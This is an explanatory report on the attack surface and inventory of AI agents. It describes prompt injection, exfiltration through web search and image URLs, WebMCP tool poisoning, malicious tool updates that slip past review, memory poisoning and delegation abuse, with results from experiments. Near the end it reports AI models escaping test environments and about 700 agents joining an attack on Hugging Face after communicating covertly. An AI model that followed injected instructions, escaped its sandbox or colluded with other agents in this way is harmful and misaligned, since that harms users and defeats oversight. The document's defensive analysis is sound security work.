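Limited experimental evidence supports withholding tools. *VeriGrey* (2026), which presents a method for finding attacks on agents, added a tool filter to Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The filter stopped many of the attacks, and the agent still produced a patch for the code every time. But with the filter in place, VeriGrey's method completed five of its injected tasks, and a simpler attack method completed three. This is roughly what one would expect, because a coding agent has to run commands to do its work, and an attacker can do a great deal with that ability.

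The software must also refuse any call to a tool outside the set shown to the model, even if the model produces the tool's name from somewhere else. Iyer and Babu state this as an assumption of their method. If a harness shows the assistant only read_email but would still execute a call to send_email, an attacker can still reach send_email. An instruction to summarise and do nothing else doesn't prevent this either, because it works only if the model obeys it.

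Tasks in the same conversation can also affect one another. Suppose the user asks for task A and then task C, and the harness makes issue_refund available only for task C. The stranger's email from task A is still in the context when the refund tool appears. Parkinson and his co-authors propose that a session should count as having received untrusted input until its context is discarded, even if the agent has lost access to the source. They apply the same rule to sub-agents, which inherit the session's history. By that rule, task C's footprint includes everything the assistant read for task A. Starting task C with an empty context would remove the email, provided nothing from it had been saved to memory.

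Tasks B and C remain open to attack even when the agent starts with a fresh context and has exactly the tools it needs. The customer who asks a question in task B can also hide instructions in it, and the agent needs send_email to answer. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop an attacker from misusing a legitimately authorised tool or changing the values in an authorised call.

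### When a web search carries data out

The measures depend on giving each tool a sensible rating, and search_web is hard to rate. Iyer and Babu include search tools in their low tier because searching doesn't change anything, but a search sends a query written by the model to somebody else's computer. By the older definition, search_web is therefore both an entry point and an exit point.

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers who use its research models, gives the example of a company whose agent reads internal records on possible customers and searches the web for background on each one. An attacker sets up a website that ranks well for a likely search and hides instructions in a page. If the model follows them, it puts the customer's record into its next search, and the attacker gets the private data even though the agent has only read records and searched the web. The same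 guide requires developers to let the tools that fetch private data run without approval, on the grounds that human review adds less value when a tool only reads.

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, built an agent of this kind with access to an invented company's documents. A web page contained hidden instructions to find a secret and send it out with the same tool the agent had used to read the page. Some models never leaked the secret, while the most vulnerable one leaked it in more than 70% of attempts. Those models are at least a year old, so the rates are little evidence of how current ones would behave. The researchers also sent the agent straight to the hostile page and used no protection apart from the models' own safeguards, which made the attack easier than it might be in a company.

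How much a search exposes depends on how the tool works. If it only sends words to a search engine, the search company receives them, but the attacker may not. If it also opens web addresses that the model supplies, an attacker who owns the site at one of those addresses can read the data in the site's logs. OpenAI warns in its advice on link safety that this can happen in the background, when an application loads an image or previews a link, even if the agent's answer contains nothing private. So if the application that displays the summary loads images from addresses the model wrote, task A can leak data with only read_email available, even though the count and the weighted sum would both be zero.

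An agent can also leak private data without an attacker. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* quotes ChatGPT's documentation as stating that the system can use information from connected services when it writes web searches. A user who connects a mailbox and asks for research may therefore send details from private email to a search provider even if nothing malfunctions.

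OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits how data can leave ChatGPT. It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off other features that could carry data out, including images in responses. This gives the same assistant a smaller attack surface. The setting does much less to keep out hostile instructions, which can still get in through a stored page or an uploaded file and affect the answer, according to OpenAI's help page.

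The low rating for search_web leads to a clear mistake in scoring the office assistant. The four reading tools together have a count of 0 and a weighted sum of 0, the same as read_email alone. But with all four, the assistant can read the mailbox and the customer records and then put that information into a search. Changing search_web to high would give all eight tools together a count of 5 and a weighted sum of 14, and task B would go up to 3 and 9 if it included a search. That would be too severe for a search at the start of a task, before the assistant has read anything private, although the same search may be dangerous by the third step.

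Iyer and Babu acknowledge that risk can depend on the sequence of calls, and that a tool which is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. They write that their ratings do not capture this, and leave it to future work. OpenAI's guide for security teams similarly advises testing capabilities in combination as well as separately, since an agent that can both access sensitive data and send something outside could leak that data.

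Controlling the order of steps can help. For research that involves private data, OpenAI suggests running the public web search first, without access to that data, and then making a second call that can read the data but cannot search. In task B, the assistant would look up the general answer and then lose search_web before it opened the customer's record, so it could not send the record out in a search query. But the notes from the first stage might still contain an attacker's instructions, and the second stage needs send_email to answer the customer.

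## The argument that no map made in advance can be complete

The office assistant's eight tools fit on one page, but what an attacker can do through them depends on whether the assistant is summarising email or issuing a refund. A stronger claim is that nobody can draw a complete map of such an agent's attack surface before it runs. The argument has five premises:

1. Any content the agent reads can act as an instruction, so a list of interfaces does not show what can get in.
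2. Tools can change after someone has approved them.
3. The model chooses its path through a task while the agent is running.
4. Harm can come from a combination of tools that are harmless separately.
5. Memory and delegation make today's attack surface depend on earlier runs and on other agents.

The evidence is uneven. For example, researchers have tested changing tools in controlled experiments, but the argument about memory and delegation relies mostly on scenarios. Ordinary software also updates, branches and stores data, so proponents have to show that agents differ from it in ways that affect mapping.

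### Text that does the work of code

In March 2026 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and several agents, answered a request from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for information about agent security. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a lightly adapted version of that answer in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. They argue that agents upset core assumptions about how code is separated from data, where the boundaries of authority lie and how predictably a program runs.

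Code and data have never been fully separate, because computers store both in the same memory. Li and colleagues point out that each generation of computing platforms has needed its own way to keep them apart. Desktop systems trust the installed programs and guard them against data from the internet. Web applications prevent a visitor's input from being run as a database command. Phones run apps from unknown developers, so they isolate the apps and use permissions to control what they can reach.

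In an agent, plain text functions partly as code because it steers which tools the model calls. Text that appears during a run can also steer later calls, so the agent's actions may depend on text that did not exist when the company reviewed the agent.

A list of interfaces is still useful to the company. The assistant has four reading tools, and the company could correctly write next to read_email that anyone with the user's address can send text through it. But the matching entry for the camera is much more useful, because someone with the code can trace what happens to the recorder's replies and, barring a flaw, find out everything a reply can cause. The effects of an email include anything the model might do with the other seven tools after reading it.

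Browsers also read hostile text, yet security teams still manage to protect laptops. Li and colleagues argue that agents differ because a browser isolates websites from each other and mostly leaves it to a person to move information between them, assuming the person can judge the risk. An agent that does the browsing moves the information itself, at machine speed.

The premise would no longer support the argument if models reliably ignored instructions in untrusted content, since an email would then be only data. Li and colleagues state that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, but they argue from general experience and give no failure rates. They also describe a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. The flaw did not involve the model, and an ordinary review of the software's interfaces could have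 covered it.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's name and description guarantee little if someone can change what the tool does. WebMCP, a protocol that lets websites offer tools directly to agents, makes this easy because a page can add and remove tools while an agent is working.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what happens when an attacker controls one of the outside scripts that a page loads, such as an advertising component. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each carried out four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing an online purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. The results below are averages over the models and tasks.

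| What the attacker did | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a genuine tool before its first use | 94% | 18% |
| Registered a fake tool before the genuine one | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Put the misleading text in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combined a fake tool with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |

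Replacing a tool usually derailed the task, so a user would probably notice. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way they built the fakes, and expect that a better fake could return plausible results. Misleading descriptions were harder to spot because the agent usually still finished the user's task. Resistance also depended on the wording. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the long description in all 40 runs but followed the shorter one 38% of the time, so a test with only one wording would have been misleading about the model's safety.

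The timing results support the premise less strongly. In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked if the attacker finished before the agent started, but never worked at three later points, one of them just before the first call. Lee and colleagues attribute the 94% in the main experiment to a trigger that fired before the tool's first use, but this does not fully explain why replacement never worked at the later points. Misleading descriptions provide better evidence for changes during a run. They succeeded 82% of the time when the tool appeared before any sensitive data had entered the context, 62% when it appeared afterwards, and 28% when it appeared just before the final action.

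Two simple defences stopped every leak in the experiment. One refused a second tool with the same name from a different source, and the other restricted the data outside tools could receive. The agent still called the tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The experiment used a stand-in for the browser feature instead of Chrome's own version, so the results may differ in a real browser.

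An update can also change what a tool does without changing anything the model sees. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote a harmless tool, put it through a review, and then switched the agent to a new version with the same name, description and input format. The new version did its normal job but also did something the user hadn't asked for. The extra action happened inside the tool's own code, so the attack needed no hostile instruction and no extra call from the model.

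They tried this in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The unauthorised goals were to send out a made-up credential file, place an order through a test service and overwrite a research note. Across all conditions, the attack succeeded in 97.6% of tasks, and the agent completed the user's own task in 95.9%. In the main comparison, the hidden change succeeded every time, while an update that put instructions in the tool's description succeeded in 20.2% of tasks.

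The researchers added the review before first use because the frameworks do not include one by default. When they submitted the malicious version directly, the automated reviewer blocked it in every round. But after the reviewer approved the harmless version, it did not examine the update.

Repeating the review for each update helps if the code is readable. In a further test, the reviewer rejected 98.3% of the readable malicious updates, but only 6.7% after the researchers obscured the code. Running updates in isolation and watching their behaviour worked better, raising alerts for all 30 malicious updates and none of the 30 harmless ones. But a variant that behaved well only in the test environment still got through.

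Ordinary software has the same weakness. Kan and colleagues cite the XZ Utils incident, in which a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor to a widely used Linux compression library. The camera's maker could do something similar with its next update. The established defense is pinning, or approving one exact version and refusing any other. This stops a malicious update, but it also delays repairs until someone approves the new release. An alternative is to accept only updates that change little, but in the researchers' sample, a limit strict enough to stop all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

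If an agent's tools all run on the company's own machines in pinned versions, the premise adds little to what security teams already know. It matters more when a tool runs on someone else's server, where the company has no file to compare, or when a web page supplies the tool during the task. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026), a proposal for future research, describes systems that add, modify and retire their own tools, roles and skills as they run. Reviewing such a system only when its supplier issues a release would miss many of these changes.

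### Different paths through the same task

Even if the tools stay the same, the model's output determines which ones the agent calls and in what order. Several researchers have measured how much these calls vary by giving agents the same task repeatedly.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required facts from more than one document. The models could only search, retrieve a document or answer. Over ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different action sequences, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

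The tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) are closer to the office assistant's. They included looking up contacts, scheduling meetings and sending email. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, and the average number of different tool sequences ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 across models.

Most of these sequences were much alike. Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs $a$ and $b$ as

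$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where EditDist is the smallest number of tool calls that one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one sequence into the other, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the sequences. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.87, where 1 means identical.

Two runs can have a high similarity score and still differ in a way that matters to an attacker. Suppose the assistant does task B once by reading the email, reading the customer's record, saving a draft and sending it. The next time, it also searches the web after reading the record. The sequences differ by one call and the longer one has five, so the similarity is 0.8. But the second run brings in text from a web page and may send out part of the customer's record in the search query.

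The values passed to the tools varied more than the choice of tools. Their consistency averaged 0.69 overall and 0.52 for deliberately vague requests. Yagubyan found no significant link between this variation and failed tasks and calls it benign. Much of it was harmless, such as different date formats or different wordings of the same message. But these values also include the recipient of an email and the amount of a refund, which matter for security.

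Agents sometimes use tools that nobody expected them to need. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran the same sum 290 times through a toy calculator made of three agents. In some runs an agent called the tool for parentheses although the sum contained none, because the model had added some. In most runs the managing agent did arithmetic itself, despite instructions to delegate. Its configuration neither explicitly granted it the arithmetic tools nor ruled them out. A map based on the written roles would have been wrong for most runs.

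A model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. One objection is that a company could set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable continuation. Mehta tried this in a small test with 20 questions, each run five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced the same sequence every time they were given the same question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3.

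Setting the temperature to zero may help less in longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that their scores still varied at temperature zero. With one model, the variation rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that if an agent uses a live database, a search index or a clock, a repeated run is a different experiment unless someone freezes those inputs. The same applies to the office assistant, because its mailbox changes every day.

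The premise does not depend on randomness. An attacker can write new text after the company has finished its map, and even an agent that always responds to the same text in the same way could respond differently to that new text.

Conventional programs also take different paths for different inputs. A mail server handles a login and a search differently, but its programmers wrote the branches, and a reviewer can find them in the code even when there are too many combinations to test. The office assistant's harness contains few such branches. It offers the same eight tools at every step and runs whichever call the model generates.

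A team could record every sequence if each task had only two to four, but ten runs can reveal at most ten sequences, and most of these tasks were short. Mehta found that questions that took more steps also produced more sequences. On 50 programming tasks, the average run length ranged from 10.5 steps with GPT-5 to 81.8 with Gemini 3 Pro. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined three runs of each long task with each model. In 22.5% of the model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed.

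None of the repeated-run tests exposed the agents to hostile text, so they show how much ordinary work varies but provide little evidence of where an attacker could lead an agent. The researchers counted sequences from models that date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. Estimating the paths that no recorded run has taken is a separate statistical problem.

### Harmless tools in harmful combinations

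The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of tools and steps. If any of the assistant's eight tools can follow any other, or itself, the number of call sequences with one to five steps is

$$8 + 8^2 + 8^3 + 8^4 + 8^5 = 37{,}448$$

A ninth tool would raise the total to 66,429. Eight tools and up to ten steps allow more than 1.2 billion sequences. These figures distinguish steps only by tool name, so an email to the customer and an email to a stranger count as the same step.

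Such a list would be of little use to a reviewer. Many of the sequences serve no practical purpose, such as checking the calendar five times in a row. About three quarters of the 37,448 sequences contain send_email or issue_refund, so flagging every sequence that contains a high-risk tool would flag most of the list.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched public MCP servers for three kinds of tool that can do harm when combined: those that bring in outside text, those that read private data and those that can send data over the network. In their example, a user asks an agent for recent social media posts on a topic, and one post contains hidden instructions. The agent then reads a local file of access keys and emails the contents to the attacker, even though all three tools work as their makers intended.

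The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and judged that an attacker could use 1,062 of them (8.7%) in such an attack. They found at least one of these tools on 370 servers (27.2%). An agent can combine tools from several servers, so a company that reviewed each server separately could approve all of them and still give its agent the complete set of tools for the attack. The census counts available tools but does not show how often people connect an agent to such a set.

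Dangerous paths can also run through a single server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) scanned 15,452 MCP server repositories automatically, then manually reviewed the highest-risk results and confirmed 118 unsafe data paths in 87 servers. That is fewer than 1 in 100 repositories, though the lower-risk results were not manually reviewed. In one server, text from an outside source could reach a dangerous operation several steps later. Programmers can fix these faults in the servers' code, but the combination that Zhao and colleagues describe would remain, because it doesn't require a fault in any of the tools.

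A company can find such combinations without listing every sequence. It can label each tool by whether it brings in outside text, reads private data or sends something out, then check whether the agent has all three abilities. With eight tools this takes a few minutes. For the office assistant, read_email gets the first two labels because it brings in messages written by strangers and reads a private mailbox. send_email gets the third, so the assistant has all three abilities.

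The check is quick and correct, but it would flag almost any assistant that reads and answers email. It cannot distinguish task B from an attack on task B because both use the same tools. It also depends on the labels, and it is easy to label a tool as read-only when it also sends data out, as with search_web. Whether such a worst-case warning is enough depends on what the company can do about it.

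### Memory and other agents

An assistant that works alone and starts every run with an empty context could do much the same things on Friday as on Monday, provided nobody has changed its tools or permissions. If it has memory, what it could do may change even when its tools and permissions don't. For example, a stranger's email on Monday might lead the assistant to save a note that refund confirmations should also go to an outside address. When the user asks for task C on Friday, the customer's message is harmless and the tools are the same, but the harness loads the note into the context, and the assistant may send the stranger a copy of the confirmation.

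Stored data can also cause trouble without an attacker. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may save an incorrect fact that affects later decisions, and that a recovery mechanism may repeat an action after the situation has changed.

The older definition of an attack surface can include memory, because the memory store is an untrusted data item. A company could also record the source of each note, or clear the memory between tasks. The map can therefore show that the memory exists and who can write to it. But a saved note's effect on the assistant is as hard to predict as an email's, and the danger lasts until someone removes the note.

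Delegation extends the attack surface beyond the agent's own tools. Suppose the company removes issue_refund from the assistant but lets it send requests to a billing agent that has the tool. If the billing agent trusts those requests, an attacker who steers the assistant can still cause a refund. Li and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, and add that agents that share files or memory can trigger each other's actions without a clear chain of authorisation.

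Trust between agents may also develop after deployment. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs, which the evaluation could not have covered because that trust did not exist yet. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

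A permission can become outdated in a similar way. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies warned that when a system checks permissions once at start-up instead of at every call, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that no longer fits the situation. Their example is an agent that sorts customer support requests and looks up account information. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisations and can call sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Poor separation then lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

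Conventional systems also store authorisations and trust each other, and checking permissions at each call is a familiar remedy. It would close the gap in the support example if the check used up-to-date rules. However, a reviewer can usually tell from code and configuration which conventional service calls which, whereas an agent may choose or even create its helper during the run. The scenarios make it plausible that this matters, but it remains unclear how often memory or delegation causes harm in practice.

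### Agents with fixed workflows

Many agents have much less freedom than the office assistant. A programmer can fix the order of the steps in code and use the model only for particular jobs, such as extracting an order number from a message or writing a reply. Task C could work this way, with two possible paths instead of thousands. The software would always read the customer's request, look up the order and ask the user to approve the refund. If the user agreed, it would issue the refund and send a confirmation. Otherwise it would stop.

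*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, makes the same distinction. It treats the total number of possible paths as something that generally can't be computed exactly and may be infinite for open-ended agents. But if the agent has an explicit graph of its steps, the method can list all paths up to a chosen length and obtain a finite upper limit.

The premise that the model chooses its own path is weak for these agents, and so is the premise about changing tools if the developers pin the versions. A fixed workflow will still run a malicious update if one is installed. Untrusted text also remains a problem, because a customer's message could still influence the order number or the wording of the confirmation. The software should therefore check such values against the company's records, which is much less work than anticipating every use of eight tools.

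### What the premises establish

An access path is a chain of steps that leads from something an attacker can influence to data or an action that matters. Let $R$ be the set of all access paths that the agent's tools and permissions allow when the team draws the map, and let $T$ be the set of those the agent will take before the next review. If the permissions work and nothing changes, $T$ lies within $R$. The team can work out $R$, at least in broad terms, but cannot know $T$ in advance.

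A static map must therefore either cover all the paths in $R$, most of which the agent may never take, or leave some out. If it leaves some out, perhaps because they look unlikely, an attacker can try to steer the agent onto one of them.

The same choice hardly matters for the camera, which has two permitted connections and uses both, so a map of everything allowed is short and close to what actually happens. For the office assistant, such a map covers far more than the assistant does on any given day, because the model chooses the path, the text it reads can influence that choice, and the tools can combine in many ways.

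Changes to tools, memory and delegation cause a different problem because they can alter $R$ itself, so a map that covered every permitted path on Monday may omit some by Friday. For an agent whose tools can change during a run, no map made in advance can be complete in the ordinary sense. If a company fixes the tools, their versions, the permissions and the connections to other agents, it can make a map that omits nothing, but the map will include a great deal that never happens. It follows from the argument that such a map cannot also predict what a flexible agent will do.

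A map can still be useful. If it shows that the assistant can issue refunds, the company has a reason to cap them, even if nobody can predict which email will lead to one. A map that covers everything the permissions allow can also rule out some attacks, which can be even more valuable. If neither the assistant nor any agent it can call has access to the payroll system, and its tools cannot get around that restriction, then no email can make it change anyone's salary.

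## What an asset inventory of agents records and misses

A company can keep a list of its agents even if it can't predict everything they will do. An asset inventory records what an organisation has, who is responsible for each item, what software it runs and what needs fixing. If a researcher publishes a flaw in one version of a camera's software, the security team can search the inventory for cameras running that version and call their owners. A list of agents would be just as useful if a supplier discovered that someone had tampered with one of its tools.

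### Which parts of a device record carry over

The table compares typical fields in a device record with what they would contain for the office assistant.

| Field | For the camera | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Identifies one camera for life | No equivalent, since many copies can run from the same files |
| Network address | Shows where to reach and scan it | Gives the server's address, which is the same for every task |
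| Owner | The person to call | The person to call |
| Make and software version | Links the camera to published flaws | Works for the harness and for tools with fixed versions, less well for anything a supplier runs on its own servers |
| Permitted connections | Covers most of the ways in and out | Leaves out what the tools can do |
| Last seen | Shows whether the camera is still in use | The date of the last run is more useful |

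OpenAI advises companies to record each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take, even if the agent is still on trial. The entries for reach and actions correspond to the camera's permitted connections. OpenAI also recommends a separate inventory of approved tools that lists each tool's expected effect and the agents that may use it.

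Network scans that find printers are poor at finding agents, because a server looks the same from outside whether or not it runs one. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft of guidance for organisations that use AI, suggests sorting network traffic into four groups: traffic from outside, and internal traffic from people, ordinary automated programs and AI tools. An unexplained flow in the AI group could come from an agent that nobody registered.

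The same draft warns that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing products, which makes an inventory harder to keep current. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion article by the marketing chief of the security company Mimecast, calls for a live inventory instead of a quarterly list, because suppliers switch on AI features in products that a company approved two years ago. The inventory can then go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Mimecast has a commercial interest in this advice, but the problem is real for any company that buys software.

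### What counts as one agent

A device inventory has one row per machine. It is less obvious what a row in an agent inventory should stand for.

Suppose two employees use the same office assistant software, one in customer service who may refund orders and one in marketing who may not. A hostile email could lead to a refund only if it went to the customer service employee. An inventory with a single row for both would give the wrong access for at least one of them.

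If the assistant signs in as each employee, the logs will also show the employee issuing the refund. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for a public meeting in May, warns that when agents use human credentials, an organisation can no longer prove who did what. OpenAI likewise advises companies to keep agents' identities separate from employees' identities.

If the company replaces the assistant's model, then for the purposes of security testing, the assistant is a new agent. Different models are vulnerable to hostile text in different places, so tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one. An inventory could still list the assistant as the same asset, as it would a camera after a software update, because its owner, tools and credentials haven't changed.

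Sub-agents are even harder to inventory. If the assistant starts a sub-agent that runs for one minute, a weekly check has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see sub-agents or long chains of delegation. Unlike a container, a sub-agent may have no stored image to examine, because the agent that starts it can write its instructions during the run.

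The agencies' advice suggests a way to record such helpers without scanning for them. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a trusted registry, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. A helper would then have to register before using a protected service. They also advise letting agents delegate work without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and the system records who granted what to whom. A helper that inherits its parent's credentials would get around the registry, because the service would identify it as the parent.

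### OpenAI's combined identity

In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI proposes to identify an agent by several pieces of information together instead of a single name or credential. For the office assistant on task C, these would be:

- **Bill of materials:** the software behind the assistant, including its harness and the code for its tools.
- **Runtime identity:** the particular running copy that does the work, such as one process on one of the company's servers.
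- **Task:** the request to refund a specific order and confirm it, tied to the user who made the request and to the running copy.
- **Session:** the period of work in which the request is carried out, often together with an identifier for the client, the program through which the agent gets access.

Under this scheme, the two employees' assistants have the same bill of materials but different tasks and sessions. If the bill of materials includes the model, replacing the model alone changes it. A helper could have its own runtime identity and carry the identifier of the task that led to its creation, so an investigator could trace it to the user.

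Only part of this identity fits in an inventory. The company knows the bill of materials before the assistant starts and can register the running copy when it starts. But a task doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so tasks and sessions belong in a log. To investigate a wrongful refund, the team would look up the task and the running copy in the log, then use the inventory to find the software and its owner. OpenAI wants this evidence to show under whose authority the agent acted. Its guide reports no trial of the scheme, so it is unclear how well companies can join these records.

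### What a bill of materials leaves out

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer organisations that buy agent systems to CISA's guidance on these lists. OpenAI expects an agent's bill of materials to document the agent's software and provide evidence of where each component came from and whether anyone has altered it. It gives the example of the AI bill of materials project at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance.

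Such a list would help against malicious updates like those Kan and colleagues tested if it included a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint would show that the code had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. If the tool or the model runs on a supplier's servers, the company may have no file to fingerprint and must rely on the supplier's information. OpenAI acknowledges that a company using an agent may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure behind it.

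A list of components also shows little about what an agent can access. Two copies of the assistant can have identical software but different mailboxes, credentials and refund limits. The list doesn't include new input either, such as an email that arrived this morning. A company could have an accurate bill of materials for every agent without knowing who can send them text.

### What inventories find

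Inventories help most with unused agents, which may still have working credentials. Arrakis Security, which sells security products, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports the October 2026 results.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Enabled agents that had not run for 60 days | About 76% |
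| Enabled agents that had not run for 180 days | 44% |
| Dormant agents that someone outside could start through an unsigned webhook | About a quarter |
| Agents with at least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% |
| Agents with keys or tokens in their settings that never expire | 19% |
| Agents connected to at least one sensitive service | 70% |

A webhook is a web address that starts a program when another system sends it a message. If the messages are unsigned, the agent cannot check who sent them, and in some cases anyone who knows the address can start the agent. Arrakis also counted a trigger as unsecured if it accepted requests from addresses it should reject, or accepted the same request twice. An agent started through an unsecured trigger has all the access its stored credentials allow.

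Arrakis measured dormancy from the last recorded run, so the 60-day figure includes some agents that are still in use but run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure is better evidence of abandonment, because a quarterly agent would normally have run at least once in that time. If a quarter of the 76% that were dormant could be started from outside, those agents made up about 19% of all enabled agents in the sample.

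Arrakis measured its own customers and has a commercial interest in alarming results. Companies that buy such a product may have more agents than most, or may be more careful with them. Help Net Security does not report how many customers took part, so a few companies with many abandoned agents could account for much of the total. The figures are good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

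They also don't show how many organisations keep a current register, and there seems to be no independent figure for that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closest. It presents a survey commissioned by Strata, which sells identity software, and describes organisations that deploy hundreds of agents without policies for managing the agents' identities. Such organisations probably lack a complete register too, but a company can have a list without a policy, or a policy that nobody follows. A convincing survey would have to compare each organisation's list with the agents actually running.

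### What NIST's guidance asks for

Much of the detailed guidance on inventories comes from NIST, which publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls and adding advice on how to apply them. NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI, with one volume planned for agents. As of January, NIST (2026) planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

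The agent overlay sets no inventory requirements yet, because NIST has not published a draft. On 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The project had just changed its name because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST will use more than 500 responses to a government request for information about agent security to inform the overlay.

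The January outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. Its incomplete list of controls includes change control and least privilege but not an inventory. One likely reason is that NIST assumes organisations already have ordinary security controls, and an inventory is among the most basic.

The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* gives more specific advice. It recommends that inventories include models, keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions, but it puts this list under the use of AI for cyber defence. For the protection of AI systems in general, the same entry says only that standard practices apply and notes that embedded AI can be hard to identify. A company reading the draft for advice on its office assistant could easily miss the longer list.

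NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed changes to that draft in May that would fill some of the gap. It suggests giving each agent a unique identity and credentials, and keeping an inventory of the tools, connectors, outside services and actions available to agents. It also proposes identifying uses that involve sensitive data or autonomous decisions, so that protection can match the risk, and reviewing permissions periodically. These were ideas for discussion, and the final text may differ.

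### Old access problems and new uses

Much of what Arrakis found is familiar from cleaning up old user accounts. The TechRadar article argues that agents mainly inherit the access of the people who set them up, and that companies should apply to agents the reviews and leaving procedures they already use for staff. Otherwise, an agent may keep using the access of someone who left months ago. The article also cites three incidents this year in which AI models got out of test environments. By its account, only OpenAI's models found a new way out, while those at Anthropic and Meta used an opening that a person had left by mistake.

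The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within existing security programmes. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software.

The argument is convincing for dormant agents. An inventory may be the best way to find them, because an agent that hasn't run for six months produces no recent activity for a monitoring system to detect. Removing its credentials doesn't require predicting what a model would do.

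The argument is weaker for agents in use. The OpenAI incident involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An inventory could have listed every agent with the correct owner and software and still described them as isolated.

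The TechRadar article partly concedes this point, noting that access controls do not show what happens within the permitted area and that an agent can gradually do more than anyone intended without breaking a rule. Arrakis also recorded problems with agents' settings and access separately from what the agents did while running, such as sending requests to addresses found in a tool's description.

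An agent's record can also miss access the agent gains by delegating tasks. Some agents in the Arrakis sample could pass a task to another agent that had its own credentials, so each agent's record needs to include the other agents it can call.

Even a record of a real danger may not help a company decide what to fix first. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 agent products, which found that nearly all had the conditions for a single hostile document to take them over. An inventory could flag those conditions, but it would flag almost every agent, so the company would still need to know what each one is used for.

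### A record for the office assistant

A usable record for the assistant could fit on one page. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of customer service; answers customers and handles refunds |
| User and authority | One named employee; may approve refunds of up to £50 each |
| Software | Model and harness, each with its version |
| Tools | The eight tools, each with its version, supplier and expected effect |
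| Credentials | Separate ones for the mailbox, customer records, calendar and payment system, each with an expiry date |
| Ways to start it | A request from the signed-in user; no webhook |
| Untrusted inputs | Email, web pages, customers' notes, calendar invitations, saved memory |
| Outbound destinations | Any email address; the search provider and any site the search tool opens; the payment system |
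| Other agents it can call | None |
| Last run | Filled in automatically |
| Triggers for review | A new or changed tool, model, data source or server; more autonomy; a new owner; 60 days without a run |

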